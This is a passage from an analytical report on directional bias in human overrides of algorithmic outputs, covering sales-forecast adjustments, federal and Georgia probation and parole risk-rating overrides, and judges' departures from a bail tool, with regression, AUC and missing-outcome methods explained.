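A regression can estimate how far planners should have moved their forecasts. An auditor who has the three numbers for each product and period can fit:

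*Actual sales − system forecast = b₁ × raise + b₂ × cut + error*

The left-hand side is the correct movement. "Raise" is the number of units the planner added, or zero if there was no raise, and "cut" is the number removed, entered as a negative number. A coefficient of 1 means moves in that direction were the right size on average. If *b₁* is 0.4, a raise of 100 should have been 40. A coefficient above 1 means the moves were too small, and one near zero means they carried no information. Dividing every figure by the product's usual variation in sales keeps the best-selling products from dominating the result.

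Fildes and colleagues fitted a version of this model to raises and cuts separately, with its own weight for the system forecast. For the manufacturers, the coefficient was 0.45 for raises and 0.99 for cuts. The retailer's coefficients, 0.27 and 0.62, are harder to interpret because its system forecasts also needed scaling down, with weights of 0.86 and 0.91.

The gap between the two coefficients points to a directional bias. Planners who overreacted equally to good and bad news might have a coefficient of 0.45 in both directions, and their excess raises and cuts would roughly cancel out if they made both equally often. With the manufacturers' coefficients, the errors do not cancel. Suppose a planner raises one forecast by 100 units and cuts another by 100. The net movement is zero, so there is no lean. The correct movements were +45 and −99, a net of −54, so the directional bias is 0 − (−54)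 = +54 units.

Different mistakes can produce the same coefficient because it is an average. A coefficient of 0.45 could mean that every raise of 100 should have been 45, which suggests that planners exaggerate good news. It could also mean that they often misread the news, and that 60% of those raises should have been 95 while the other 40% should have been cuts of 30, since 0.6 × 95 − 0.4 × 30 = 45. An audit should therefore report the share of adjustments made in the wrong direction alongside the coefficients.

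### Using the regression as a correction

The same coefficients can correct future forecasts:

*Corrected forecast = system forecast + b₁ × raise + b₂ × cut*

With *b₁* at 0.45, the raise from 600 to 650 becomes a raise to 622.5. When sales come to 580, this correction reduces the error from 70 units to 42.5, but it can't turn a raise in the wrong direction into a cut.

A fair test has to use coefficients from earlier periods to correct later ones. Fildes and colleagues estimated theirs on about 80% of each company's data and tested them on the rest. They compared the correction with a simpler rule that halves every adjustment. The average percentage errors in the test data were:

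| | System forecast | Planners' forecast | Adjustment halved | Regression correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raises | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, cuts | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raises | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, cuts | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Halving made the raises more accurate but the cuts less accurate, since the cuts were already about right or too small. The regression treats the two directions differently, so it improved on the planners' forecasts in all four rows. For the manufacturers' raises, though, it did no better on average than the software's forecast alone. Its median error was still lower than the software's, at 18.9% against 21.0%, so those raises contained some useful information.

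Other researchers have had similar success. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) found that a considerable part of the error in final forecasts was systematic and therefore predictable. Its simplest models, which predict the error from the adjustment alone, were robust and efficient. *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) found that giving the experts' adjustments less weight made the forecasts in the drug company's data more accurate. A debiasing procedure also worked in the 2025 reanalysis.

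A correction stays accurate only while planners adjust forecasts as they did before. If they learn that the software halves their upward adjustments, they may double them to compensate.

### When the "forecast" is really a stock level

The retailer's results are the main objection to reading all this as bias. By raising forecasts, its planners doubled the average error, and 83% of the raised figures were higher than actual sales. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often choosing a level that demand had only a small chance of exceeding, so that the shops would not run out, rather than estimating expected sales. If the software forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. The 550 may be the right amount to stock even though it is too high as an estimate of sales.

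The wrong-sided adjustments fit this account. When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the median error of the system forecast was zero, so sales fell below it about half the time. An auditor would expect this if the planners were adding a safety margin to a sound forecast rather than predicting higher sales. But planners acting on worthless market news would produce the same pattern. At the manufacturers, the system forecasts that planners raised had been too low, so those planners were at least partly responding to real demand.

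In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) assume that forecasts are sensible given the losses the forecaster suffers from errors, then work out what those losses must be. In the simplest version, each unit of shortfall causes one fixed loss and each unit of excess causes another.

Consider a planner deciding whether to add one more unit to the figure. If sales fall below the figure, which happens with probability *P*, the extra unit goes unsold. Otherwise it prevents a lost sale. A sensible planner keeps adding units until the two expected costs are equal:

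*P × cost of an unsold unit = (1 − P) × cost of a lost sale*

Rearranging gives:

*Cost of a lost sale ÷ cost of an unsold unit = P ÷ (1 − P)*

A reviewer's threshold for flagging a case depends on the same balance between two kinds of error, but here the auditor infers the balance from the decisions. An earlier version, *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* by Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), shows why this is possible. If the forecaster's model is correct, *P* is the probability that the outcome falls below the forecast, so the auditor can estimate it by counting how often that happens. Sales were lower than forecast for 83% of the retailer's raised forecasts, so the implied ratio is 0.83 ÷ 0.17, or about 5 to 1. The share at the manufacturers was 66%, which implies about 2 to 1.

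### Whether anyone intended the ratio

If the planners understood demand correctly, their costs for the two errors would have to be in a ratio of 5 to 1. But a planner who considered both errors equally bad and was too optimistic could also end up above actual sales 83% of the time. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) show that standard tests of rationality cannot distinguish between these two forecasters. They studied 108 forecasters of US economic growth, most of whom had forecast too low on average. Close to 30% failed a test of rationality that assumed equal costs, but only about 5% failed when the test allowed unequal costs, roughly what chance would produce. The researchers caution that the tests are weak when each forecaster has made few forecasts, so passing one is not strong evidence of good judgment.

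The method can still test whether a single cost ratio explains planners' choices. If planners understand demand and have a fixed cost ratio of 5 to 1, sales should fall below their figures about 83% of the time, regardless of what the planners knew when they set them. If the share were 95% after a good month and 70% after a bad one, no single ratio could explain their choices.

The retailer's cuts allow a rough version of this check. Sales fell below the reduced figures only about 46% of the time, which implies a ratio of slightly less than 1 to 1. A fixed ratio of 5 to 1 therefore can't explain both the raises and the cuts. The planners may have been setting stock levels only for some products, such as those on promotion, or may have been too optimistic about the products whose forecasts they raised.

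The best evidence that a company intended the ratio would be a target set in advance, such as having enough stock in 83% of weeks. Its accounts should also show that a lost sale costs about five times as much as an unsold unit, and the ratio should be higher for products with large profit margins and lower for those that spoil quickly. Fildes and Goodwin report that nobody at the retailer had decided what chance of running out was acceptable or checked whether the adjustments led to too much or too little stock. The planners may have had a good reason to aim high, but there is no sign that anyone chose 5 to 1.

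Even an intended margin can cause trouble if the company labels the figure a forecast, because another department may take it as expected sales and add its own safety stock.

Asking planners what they meant may not settle the matter either. Fahimnia and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants' forecasts reflected the company's target for keeping products in stock, even though researchers told them to predict the most likely demand and rewarded accuracy. In their own experiment, they tested 313 people, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters, with stock targets of 85% and 98.5%. Participants were more prone to forecast too high during promotions when the target was high. Whether the product was perishable made no clear difference, although unsold perishable goods are more likely to go to waste. A planner can therefore sincerely report estimating demand while adding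 a safety margin that doesn't match the costs.

Profit can be a better test than accuracy when forecasting too high and forecasting too low have unequal costs. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops where merchants could override the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm. Their overrides raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. An auditor who looked only at forecast errors might recommend ending adjustments that increase profit.

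### Separating costs from bias across products

Franses, Legerstee and Paap (2016), in *Estimating loss functions of experts*, tried to separate unequal costs from plain bias in 24,897 of the drug company's forecasts, made by 35 experts for 1,038 products. Their method relies on differences between products. An expert guarding against shortages should add a bigger margin for products with erratic sales than for those with steady sales. In the researchers' model, plain bias adds the same number of units to every product.

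On average, the experts behaved as if a forecast that was too low was 1.4 times as bad as one that was too high. This is equivalent to choosing a figure that sales would fall below 58% of the time. The same calculation for the software's forecasts gave 1.03, which is close to equal weight for the two errors. Under a strict significance test, 15 experts showed only unequal weighting, five showed only bias, six showed both and nine showed neither.

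This split depends on the assumed shape of the costs. When Franses and colleagues assumed instead that the cost of a shortfall rises almost exponentially with its size, only 12 experts had significantly unequal costs and 16 had a significant bias. They preferred the first version because its remaining errors fitted the model's assumptions better. But an optimist who overestimates erratic products by more than steady ones would look like someone guarding against shortages. The method makes unequal costs a plausible explanation for much of the upward lean at this company but does not rule out optimism.

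### Evidence of forecasts that are too low

Some experiments have found the opposite bias. In *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal (2015) asked participants to adjust a baseline forecast for a coming promotion, using past sales and written information about its prospects. Participants consistently underestimated the effect of promotions. If a promotion will add 100 units and everyone adds 60, every adjustment is upward, but the forecasts are still 40 units too low (a bias of −40).

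Fahimnia and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people forecast too low for promotions and too high for normal periods. In field data they cite from a manufacturer, planners' adjustments for promotions were often too large. The results differ perhaps because participants in a laboratory have no sales colleagues urging them on. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the excessive upward adjustments at the companies they studied to innate optimism, reinforced by the enthusiasm of sales and marketing staff. The experiments suggest that the staff's enthusiasm may matter more than innate optimism.

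Surveys of forecasters do not agree on a direction either. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1994 survey in which 70.4% of US respondents preferred to forecast too low. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a later survey in which 63.9% of forecasters considered forecasting too low the more costly error. According to *Judgmental forecasting in the presence of loss functions*, previous studies found significant bias in most practical forecasts, upward in some organisations and downward in others. The drug maker in the four-company study preferred to forecast too high, yet its final forecasts were the least biased of the four, so a stated preference is not a reliable measure of actual bias.

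### Adjusting the forecasts of newer AI systems

Most of this evidence concerns people overriding simple statistical software. Research on newer systems has focused more on how much people intervene and whether it helps than on whether they adjust forecasts up or down. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with AI. Managers made larger adjustments when the AI performed poorly, and they reacted more strongly to its errors than to a traditional model's. If planners keep exaggerating good news, larger adjustments would also increase the upward bias.

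People sometimes rely on AI rather than react against it. Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the synergies in human-AI hybrids*, studied more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions at a bakery business over 69 months and found that staff quickly came to rely on the AI's forecasts. In a retail field experiment, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that human intervention complemented machine-learning forecasts best for long-range forecasts under low uncertainty and was least likely to help with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty.

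*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) shows direction more clearly, although it concerns orders rather than forecasts. Participants could change the order quantities that a large language model recommended, and their changes improved the results. For a blazer that sold less in summer and more towards autumn, they ordered less than the AI recommended in summer and more later on. For another product, the AI sometimes failed to notice that earlier orders had gone missing, and participants ordered considerably more than it recommended. An auditor who saw only the second product, or only the blazer's summer orders, would find a strong lean in one direction, even though participants were responding sensibly to the facts.

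AI systems that adjust forecasts can also make wrong-sided adjustments. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes a system that uses judgments about related data to adjust a base forecast. In tests on data from PJM, a US electricity market, it sometimes moved the forecast away from the actual figure. Similar earlier periods had generally supported a move in the chosen direction, but the current period turned out differently. A planner with no optimism and no sales target would sometimes make the same mistake, so even an unbiased log will contain some wrong-sided adjustments. These adjustments indicate directional bias when they are more common or more harmful in one direction than in the other.

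## Probation and parole risk ratings: records in which the override can change the outcome

A probation officer who raises someone's risk rating usually changes how closely that person is supervised, which may affect whether they reoffend, whereas a planner who raises a sales forecast seldom changes demand for the product. If an officer moves someone from low to high risk and that person stays out of trouble, the officer may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly before closer supervision reduced it. Researchers can see every rearrest because everyone in these records lives in the community, unlike in bail cases, where detention hides some outcomes. But they can't see what would have happened without the override.

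### Direction in the US federal log

Cohen and colleagues analysed the first risk assessments of 259,571 people on US federal supervision from August 2012 to July 2017. Officers score each person on 15 items, on topics such as criminal history, employment and substance abuse, and the total sets the person's risk level. An officer who thinks the score misstates the risk can assign a different level with a supervisor's approval. Officers did this for 27,480 people, or 10.6%.

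The directional override rates below come from the study's published counts and rounded percentages, so most of the figures are approximate.

| Original level (points) | People | Moved up | Moved down | Upward rate | Downward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–5) | 82,300 | 12,766 | Not possible | 15.5% | – |
| Low/moderate (6–9) | 98,100 | 9,320 | 132 | 9.5% | 0.13% |
| Moderate (10–12) | 57,100 | 5,140 | 89 | 9.0% | 0.16% |
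| High (13–18) | 22,100 | Not possible | 33 | – | 0.15% |

About 1% of the overrides lowered the rating. Officers raised 11.5% of the ratings they could have raised and lowered 0.14% of those they could have lowered, so the upward rate was about 80 times the downward rate.

### Overrides that follow a policy

Written policies account for some of that lean. Officers made 12,321 of the overrides (4.8% of all cases) under a policy on people convicted of sex offences, and 93% of these put the person at the highest risk level. Another 1,931 (0.7%) fell under policies on severe mental illness, persistent violence and young people with long criminal records. The remaining 13,228 (5.1%) were discretionary, meaning the officer chose to depart from the score and had to justify that choice in writing.

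*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, an earlier federal study by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), describes the sex offence policy. The policy recommended starting these people at the highest level while officers assessed them, then lowering the rating of anyone who turned out not to be a serious danger. Both studies used first assessments, so they may have captured the initial increase and missed the later reduction.

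When an officer follows such a policy, the overrides reflect the policy's bias rather than the officer's own. The log can also mislead when an officer declines to apply the policy to someone the tool rated low, because the rating stays low and the log records agreement with the tool. That probably happened fairly often, since officers in the 2016 study overrode the ratings of only 77% of people convicted of sex offences.

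Discretionary overrides are therefore better evidence of which way reviewers themselves lean. About 98% of them raised the rating. Officers used their discretion to raise 5.5% of the ratings they could have raised and to lower 0.14% of those they could have lowered. The policies account for about half of all upward overrides, but even with those excluded, the upward rate is nearly 40 times the downward rate.

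The line between the two types is blurred because officers often gave policy reasons for overrides they had filed as discretionary (36% of them, according to Cohen and colleagues' 2020 study). Removing that many upward overrides would still leave a strong upward lean.

The officers' written reasons also raise doubt about whether their overrides added new information. In more than half of them, officers cited factors the score already measures, such as substance abuse, criminal history or employment. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. For example, a person gets points for drug use, and the officer then raises the rating for the same drug use. An officer might reply that the tool gives drug use too little weight, which rearrest data can test.

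Other reasons had little to do with risk. Officers cited location monitoring in about 9% of the discretionary overrides, and it takes up their time whether or not the person is likely to reoffend. The retailer's planners did something similar when they entered stock levels in a field labelled "forecast". *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023), a study of 15,744 people in Quebec, likewise concluded that overrides, which were rare there, stemmed from a perceived gap between predicting risk and managing it. Separate fields for the estimated risk and the level of supervision would avoid the confusion here too.

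### What the fall in accuracy measures

Cohen and colleagues tested the overrides with a common measure of predictive accuracy called the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person whom police rearrested within two years had a higher rating than a randomly chosen person they did not rearrest, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

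| Type of override | AUC of original ratings | AUC after override |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Sex offence policy | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 0.67 | 0.63 |

These figures cover only the people whose ratings officers changed. They show that the new ratings ranked those people less accurately than the old ones did, but they don't measure whether officers raised ratings more often than they lowered them. If the scale had had an extra level at the top and officers had raised every one of these ratings by one level, the ranking and the AUC would have stayed the same.

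The AUC drops to 0.51 for sex offences mostly because 93% of people share one rating. Nearly every comparison is then a tie, so the AUC would approach 0.5 even if all of them belonged at that level. The fall from 0.67 to 0.63 for discretionary overrides is smaller but more informative, because those officers spread people across the levels and still ordered them slightly less well than the points had.

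### Whether the people moved up were riskier

A researcher can test for directional bias by comparing people whom officers moved to a higher risk rating with people who had the same original rating and kept it. The 2016 study did this for 58,524 people. The table shows the share with a new arrest within 12 months.

| Original level | Left unchanged | Moved to low/moderate | Moved to moderate | Moved to high |
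|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | – | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | – | – | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – | – | – |

If the officers had been right to move 1,272 people from low to high risk, about 32% of them would have had a new arrest. Only 4.2% did, almost the same as for people whom officers left at low. Arrests for violent offences followed the same pattern. Taken at face value, these results mean that the correct shift was close to zero and nearly all of the upward shift was directional bias.

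The 2020 study seems to offer stronger evidence, but its estimate compares people at the same final risk level. Cohen and colleagues matched 25,180 people who had overrides with 25,180 who did not, using their scores, demographics and court district. The odds of rearrest were about 60% lower for those with overrides. However, this compares people who scored low and were moved up to high with people who scored high in the first place, and the first group would probably have fewer arrests even if the override had no effect.

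The study's coefficients allow a fairer comparison. They imply rearrest rates of about 6%, 18% and 29% for matched people whose ratings officers left at low, low/moderate and moderate. Among people whose ratings officers overrode from those levels, the rates were 7.0%, 18.7% and 27.9%. The two groups' rates hardly differ, as in 2016.

The few downward overrides look better informed. Officers moved 175 people down to a low rating, most of them from low/moderate, and 17 (9.7%) had a new arrest within two years, about half the usual rate for people who started at low/moderate. With so few arrests, this evidence is weak. Planners' cuts to sales forecasts were also more accurate than their raises.

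### Why the rearrest rates do not settle the question

All of these comparisons assume that the override did not affect the outcome. In fact:

*Observed rearrest rate = rate without the override + effect of the override*

The log supplies only the left-hand side. Suppose officers move 1,000 people from low to high and police later rearrest 40 of them, the same rate as among people left at low. At least three invented histories fit that result:

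| What happened | Rearrests without the override | Effect of closer supervision | Rearrests observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers misjudged the risk and supervision had no effect | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Officers spotted extra risk and supervision reduced it | 80 | −40 | 40 |
| Officers misjudged the risk and supervision exposed more offences | 30 | +10 | 40 |

Cohen and colleagues anticipate the objection that closer supervision may have prevented some rearrests. They reply that people with overrides had an overall rearrest rate of 15.0% whether grouped by original or adjusted level, so the overrides merely reshuffled the same cases. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't answer the objection. Both calculations count the same 27,480 people and the same arrests, so the two rates would match even if supervision had prevented thousands of arrests.

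The AUC has the same weakness. If officers correctly raise someone's rating and then prevent the offence, that person counts as high-rated with no arrest, which makes the new ratings look less accurate.

The 2016 study shows that overrides changed the supervision and treatment people received. Officers averaged 3.1 contacts a month with or about each person moved from low to high risk, compared with 1.1 for each person left at low. About 55% of the low-rated people with overrides received treatment under a probation office contract, compared with 10% of those without overrides.

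Still, successful supervision does not easily explain the whole pattern, because it would have had to cancel out the extra risk almost exactly at all three starting levels. Among people who started at low, it would also have had to do so whether officers moved them up one, two or three levels, even though contacts rose from 1.6 to 3.1 a month across those groups. A simpler explanation is that officers had little extra information about who would reoffend and that closer supervision made little difference to arrests. Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp (2016) offer some support for this in *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders*, which concluded that a policy for low-risk people had changed supervision without compromising community safety. None of this rules out a modest benefit from supervision that offset a modest extra risk.

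### The Georgia parole study

Parole records from Georgia show the opposite pattern. The state's algorithm scores people from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialized supervision for 9 and 10. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) covers 8,352 people released from 2013 to 2015 with scores next to a cut-off (5, 6, 8 or 9). Powell works for the state department that supervises people on parole.

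When officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, the three-year rearrest rate was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than when they followed the recommendation, depending on what the researchers controlled for. Lenient overrides had no detectable effect on rearrest. With the most controls, the margin of error for that estimate runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 1.

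If those estimates are causal, harsh overrides prevented crime, and lenient ones saved officers' time with little or no harm. Assamidanov and Powell base the causal claim on the score cut-offs and on what they describe as random assignment of officers to parolees, but neither adequately supports it.

The study compares people who had an override with people who did not, and officers chose who was in each group. Comparing people who scored 5 with people who scored 6 would instead measure the effect of the recommendation, because the two groups may be nearly identical but the algorithm recommends different supervision for them. Limiting the sample to scores near a cut-off makes people somewhat more alike, but on a ten-point scale this still kept more than half of the 16,140 cases.

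Random assignment would give each officer a similar mix of people, so a researcher could compare arrests in the caseloads of officers who often raise supervision with those of officers who seldom do. Any difference beyond chance would come from the officers. But the published estimates come from an ordinary regression that compares individuals, and officers chose whom to override even if people were assigned to them at random. The study also doesn't explain how the department randomised the assignments.

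Assamidanov and Powell argue that the lower arrest rate among people given closer supervision understates its benefit, because officers pick riskier people for it. People given harsh overrides had more arrests for violence (an average of 1.32, against 0.92 where officers followed the algorithm). But they were also older on average and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, property crimes and drugs, which usually predict less rearrest. When the researchers added criminal history to their controls, the estimated benefit shrank from 8.0 points to 6.0. It should have grown if officers had been choosing people whose records predicted more arrests. The officers may have been worried about how serious a new offence would be, which the study's outcome doesn't capture because it counts all felony and misdemeanour arrests equally.

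Even a real benefit of 6 points would not show that officers chose the right people. If closer supervision would have prevented as many arrests among people picked at random, the officers' judgment added nothing. It would be evidence of skill if closer supervision helped the people they chose more than it would have helped others with the same score.

Both sets of findings can be true, because Georgia's parolees had far more arrests to prevent. About 61% of those in the study were arrested again within three years. Among people rated low risk in the federal system, who received nearly half of the upward overrides, only about 4% were arrested again within a year, so their rate could not have fallen by 5 percentage points.

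An agency could run an experiment to distinguish misjudgment from successful supervision. Officers would record each rating change they wanted, and the agency would apply a random half of the changes and supervise the other people at their original level. Rearrests in the unchanged group would show whether the officers were right about the risk. The difference in rearrests between the two groups would show whether closer supervision helped. Officers would understandably resist this for people they consider dangerous, so a trial might cover only discretionary changes of one level.

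### How widespread the upward lean is

Canadian studies mostly agree with the federal study on direction. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, found that the adjusted ratings of 40,539 people in Ontario generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ratings. Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, found no improvement in prediction among 597 young people in Quebec.

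Guay and Parent's 2018 study of 3,646 people in Canada is an exception because staff lowered more ratings (144) than they raised (93), according to Cohen and colleagues' summary. Officers in Georgia were also slightly more likely to lower supervision than to raise it.

| Records | Share overridden | Share of overrides that went up |
|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision | 10.6% | 99% |
| Ontario | 15.4% | 94% |
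| Young people in Quebec | 33.5% | 91% |
| Guay and Parent's Canadian sample | 6.5% | 39% |
| Georgia parole | 23.6% | 49% |

These shares depend partly on how many ratings could move each way. In Georgia, officers could move people in either direction when the algorithm recommended high supervision, which is the middle level. Among the people near a cut-off who received that recommendation, officers lowered supervision for 21% and raised it for 13%. (One of the study's tables swaps the totals for harsh and lenient overrides, but the arrest rates and the full sample support this reading.) Not every group of officers, therefore, shares the upward lean in the federal log.

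Mostly lenient overrides don't guarantee better predictions. Accuracy fell after the overrides in Guay and Parent's sample too, although they reported different results for upward and downward overrides. In Ohio, McCafferty's 2015 study of 11,008 young people found a small drop in accuracy that was not statistically significant. Staff there overrode 7% of ratings, but the rate varied between counties, so a statewide figure could hide considerable differences between local offices.

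## Bail and child protection: records in which the decision hides the outcome

Parole records at least show whether police arrested each person again. Bail records often lack a comparable outcome, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Suppose a tool recommends releasing two defendants and a judge detains both. One would have fled and the other would have attended every hearing, but their log entries look the same. If the judge instead releases someone the tool recommended detaining, the records include any missed hearing or new arrest. Bail records therefore have selective outcomes, meaning outcomes that exist only for cases decided one way. An auditor can use them to find lenient overrides that turned out badly, but not harsh overrides that were unnecessary.

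Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if judges detain people partly for reasons that the data leave out, auditors cannot fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded history. For example, a judge who saw something alarming in a case file may have detained someone riskier than their record suggests.

### Overrides in one city's bail court

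*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city used a points-based tool that scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risks of missing court and of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges could override the tool for any reason. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes.

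| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases | Misconduct before trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 28,208 | 14% |
| Release | Detained (harsh override) | 3,784 | Unknown |
| Detain | Released (lenient override) | 3,142 | 29% |
| Detain | Detained | 2,721 | Unknown |

Judges overrode 54% of the tool's detention recommendations and only 12% of its release recommendations. Harsh overrides were still slightly more numerous than lenient ones, because the tool recommended release for most defendants. The overrides lowered the release rate only slightly, from the 84.5% the tool recommended to about 83%.

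Which direction has the higher override rate depends on how money bail is classified. The researchers counted defendants as released if they paid bail and got out, and as detained if they could not pay. That makes sense for studying misconduct, which depends on who is free. But 82% of the lenient overrides were releases on money bail, which the tool never recommended, and some of those judges may have expected the defendant to stay in jail. Albright counted money bail as harsh in the Kentucky study. By that definition, the judges in this city made about 12,800 harsh overrides, or 40% of release recommendations, and only about 530 lenient ones, or 9% of detention recommendations.

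Pretrial officers in the same system could also propose an override, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases and nearly always proposed detention, a tendency similar to that of federal probation officers. The published shares imply that, among people the tool recommended releasing, judges detained roughly 40% of those whose release an officer opposed and about 9% of the others. Some of the judges' harsh overrides may therefore have begun with an officer's proposal.

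### How much the missing outcomes matter

In the table, people released against the tool's advice misbehaved twice as often as those released in line with it. This doesn't by itself show that the lenient overrides were mistakes, because the tool had rated those people as riskier and 71% of them stayed out of trouble. The log has no comparable figure for harsh overrides.

A rough calculation shows how little the log reveals about directional bias. Suppose the correct decision, in hindsight, is to detain everyone who would misbehave and release everyone else. The judges moved a net 3,784 − 3,142 = 642 cases towards detention. Among people the judges released, the tool had wrongly recommended release for about 3,950 and detention for about 2,230. The correct net movement also depends on the 6,505 people in jail:

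- If all of them would have misbehaved, the correct movement was about 5,500 cases towards detention, and the judges were too lenient by about 4,900.
- If none of them would have, the correct movement was about 1,000 cases towards release, and the judges were too harsh by about 1,600.

Less extreme assumptions don't settle the direction of the judges' bias either. If detained people would have misbehaved at the same rate as released people with the same recommendation, the judges were too harsh by about 330 cases. If those detained against a release recommendation would have misbehaved at twice that rate, the judges were too lenient by about 200.

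### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether judges choose whom to release better than the tool does. Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair because a strict judge releases fewer risky people. In an invented example, a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 120 of them misbehave, a rate of 15%. The tool would release 850, of whom 136 would misbehave, or 16%. The judge's rate is lower, but the judge also releases fewer people. If the tool's cutoff moved so that it also released 800, perhaps 96 of them would misbehave, or 12%. At the same release rate, the judge's misconduct rate is 3 percentage points higher than the tool's.

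The tool ranks everyone by score, so moving the cutoff is easy. Estimating how often the people below it would misbehave if released is harder, because judges detained some of them. To address this, the researchers used the court's rotating shifts, which leave it largely to chance which judge sees each person arrested at a given time and place. The more lenient judges release some people similar to those the stricter judges detain, so the researchers can observe how they behave.

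The calculation has four steps:

1. Take everyone with a score below a given cutoff. For each judge, calculate the share released and the share of those released who misbehaved.
2. Plot the judges on a graph, draw a line through them and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates how often the whole group would misbehave if every judge released everyone.
3. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.
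4. Subtract the tool's rate from the judge's actual rate, and allow for chance variation when counting how many judges did better or worse.

For the people whom the tool recommended releasing, the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8%. For all defendants, it gave 14.7%.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15%, compared with the tool at the same release rates. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better, and the published version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), reports the same split. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too noisy to show which group a judge belongs to. Performance did persist, however. If misconduct in a judge's early cases was one percentage point higher relative to the tool, it was on average 0.69 points higher in their later cases.

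### What the result rests on

The method needs near-random assignment, a line that remains accurate when extended to 100%, and judges who are trying to do what the researchers measure. The last condition is more plausible for bail than for sentencing, because the law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might care more about violence than missed hearings, but 91% of judges still did worse than the tool when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society.

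Without the random assignment, the data would show only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the tool. The low figure assumes that every detained defendant would have misbehaved, and the high figure assumes that none would have.

Most judges also did worse than the tool in the researchers' other tests. At least 87% of judges still did worse when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. The share was 76% when they counted only missed court dates.

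The researchers' more striking estimate, that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, is less well supported. The figure fell to 20% for missed court dates alone and rose to 92% for violent offences. It also depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released. Since 15.9% of the released defendants did, this implies that only about 9% of the detained ones would have, which is surprisingly low for a group with more prior arrests than those released. An error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change the 9% by about six points.

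Results from elsewhere are also less favourable to tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which a widely used pretrial tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than judges did on their own, so many lenient overrides of it would have corrected its errors. In the first randomised trial of such a tool in court, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them.

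### Skill without direction

Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't show whether judges lean towards detention or release, because the comparison deliberately holds the release rate fixed. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking but wants to detain twice as many people as it recommends would override the tool only towards detention, yet would match it perfectly when compared at the same release rate.

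Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between a judge's performance and how often that judge overrode the tool. The better judges were spread across the range of release rates, and better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar scores. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. For example, the worse judges were much less likely to release people with an out-of-state address, although having such an address did not predict misconduct particularly well.

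### A temporary swing towards detention

One part of the study does show a direction. The researchers looked at what happened after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case gave the judge almost no information about the next defendant.

Over the judge's next four shifts, the release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points. The drop was largest in the second shift and had disappeared by the fourth. It was concentrated among people the tool recommended releasing, so harsh overrides rose by 5.2 points. Release rates fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. The worse judges accounted for the whole effect, although the difference between them and the better judges could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

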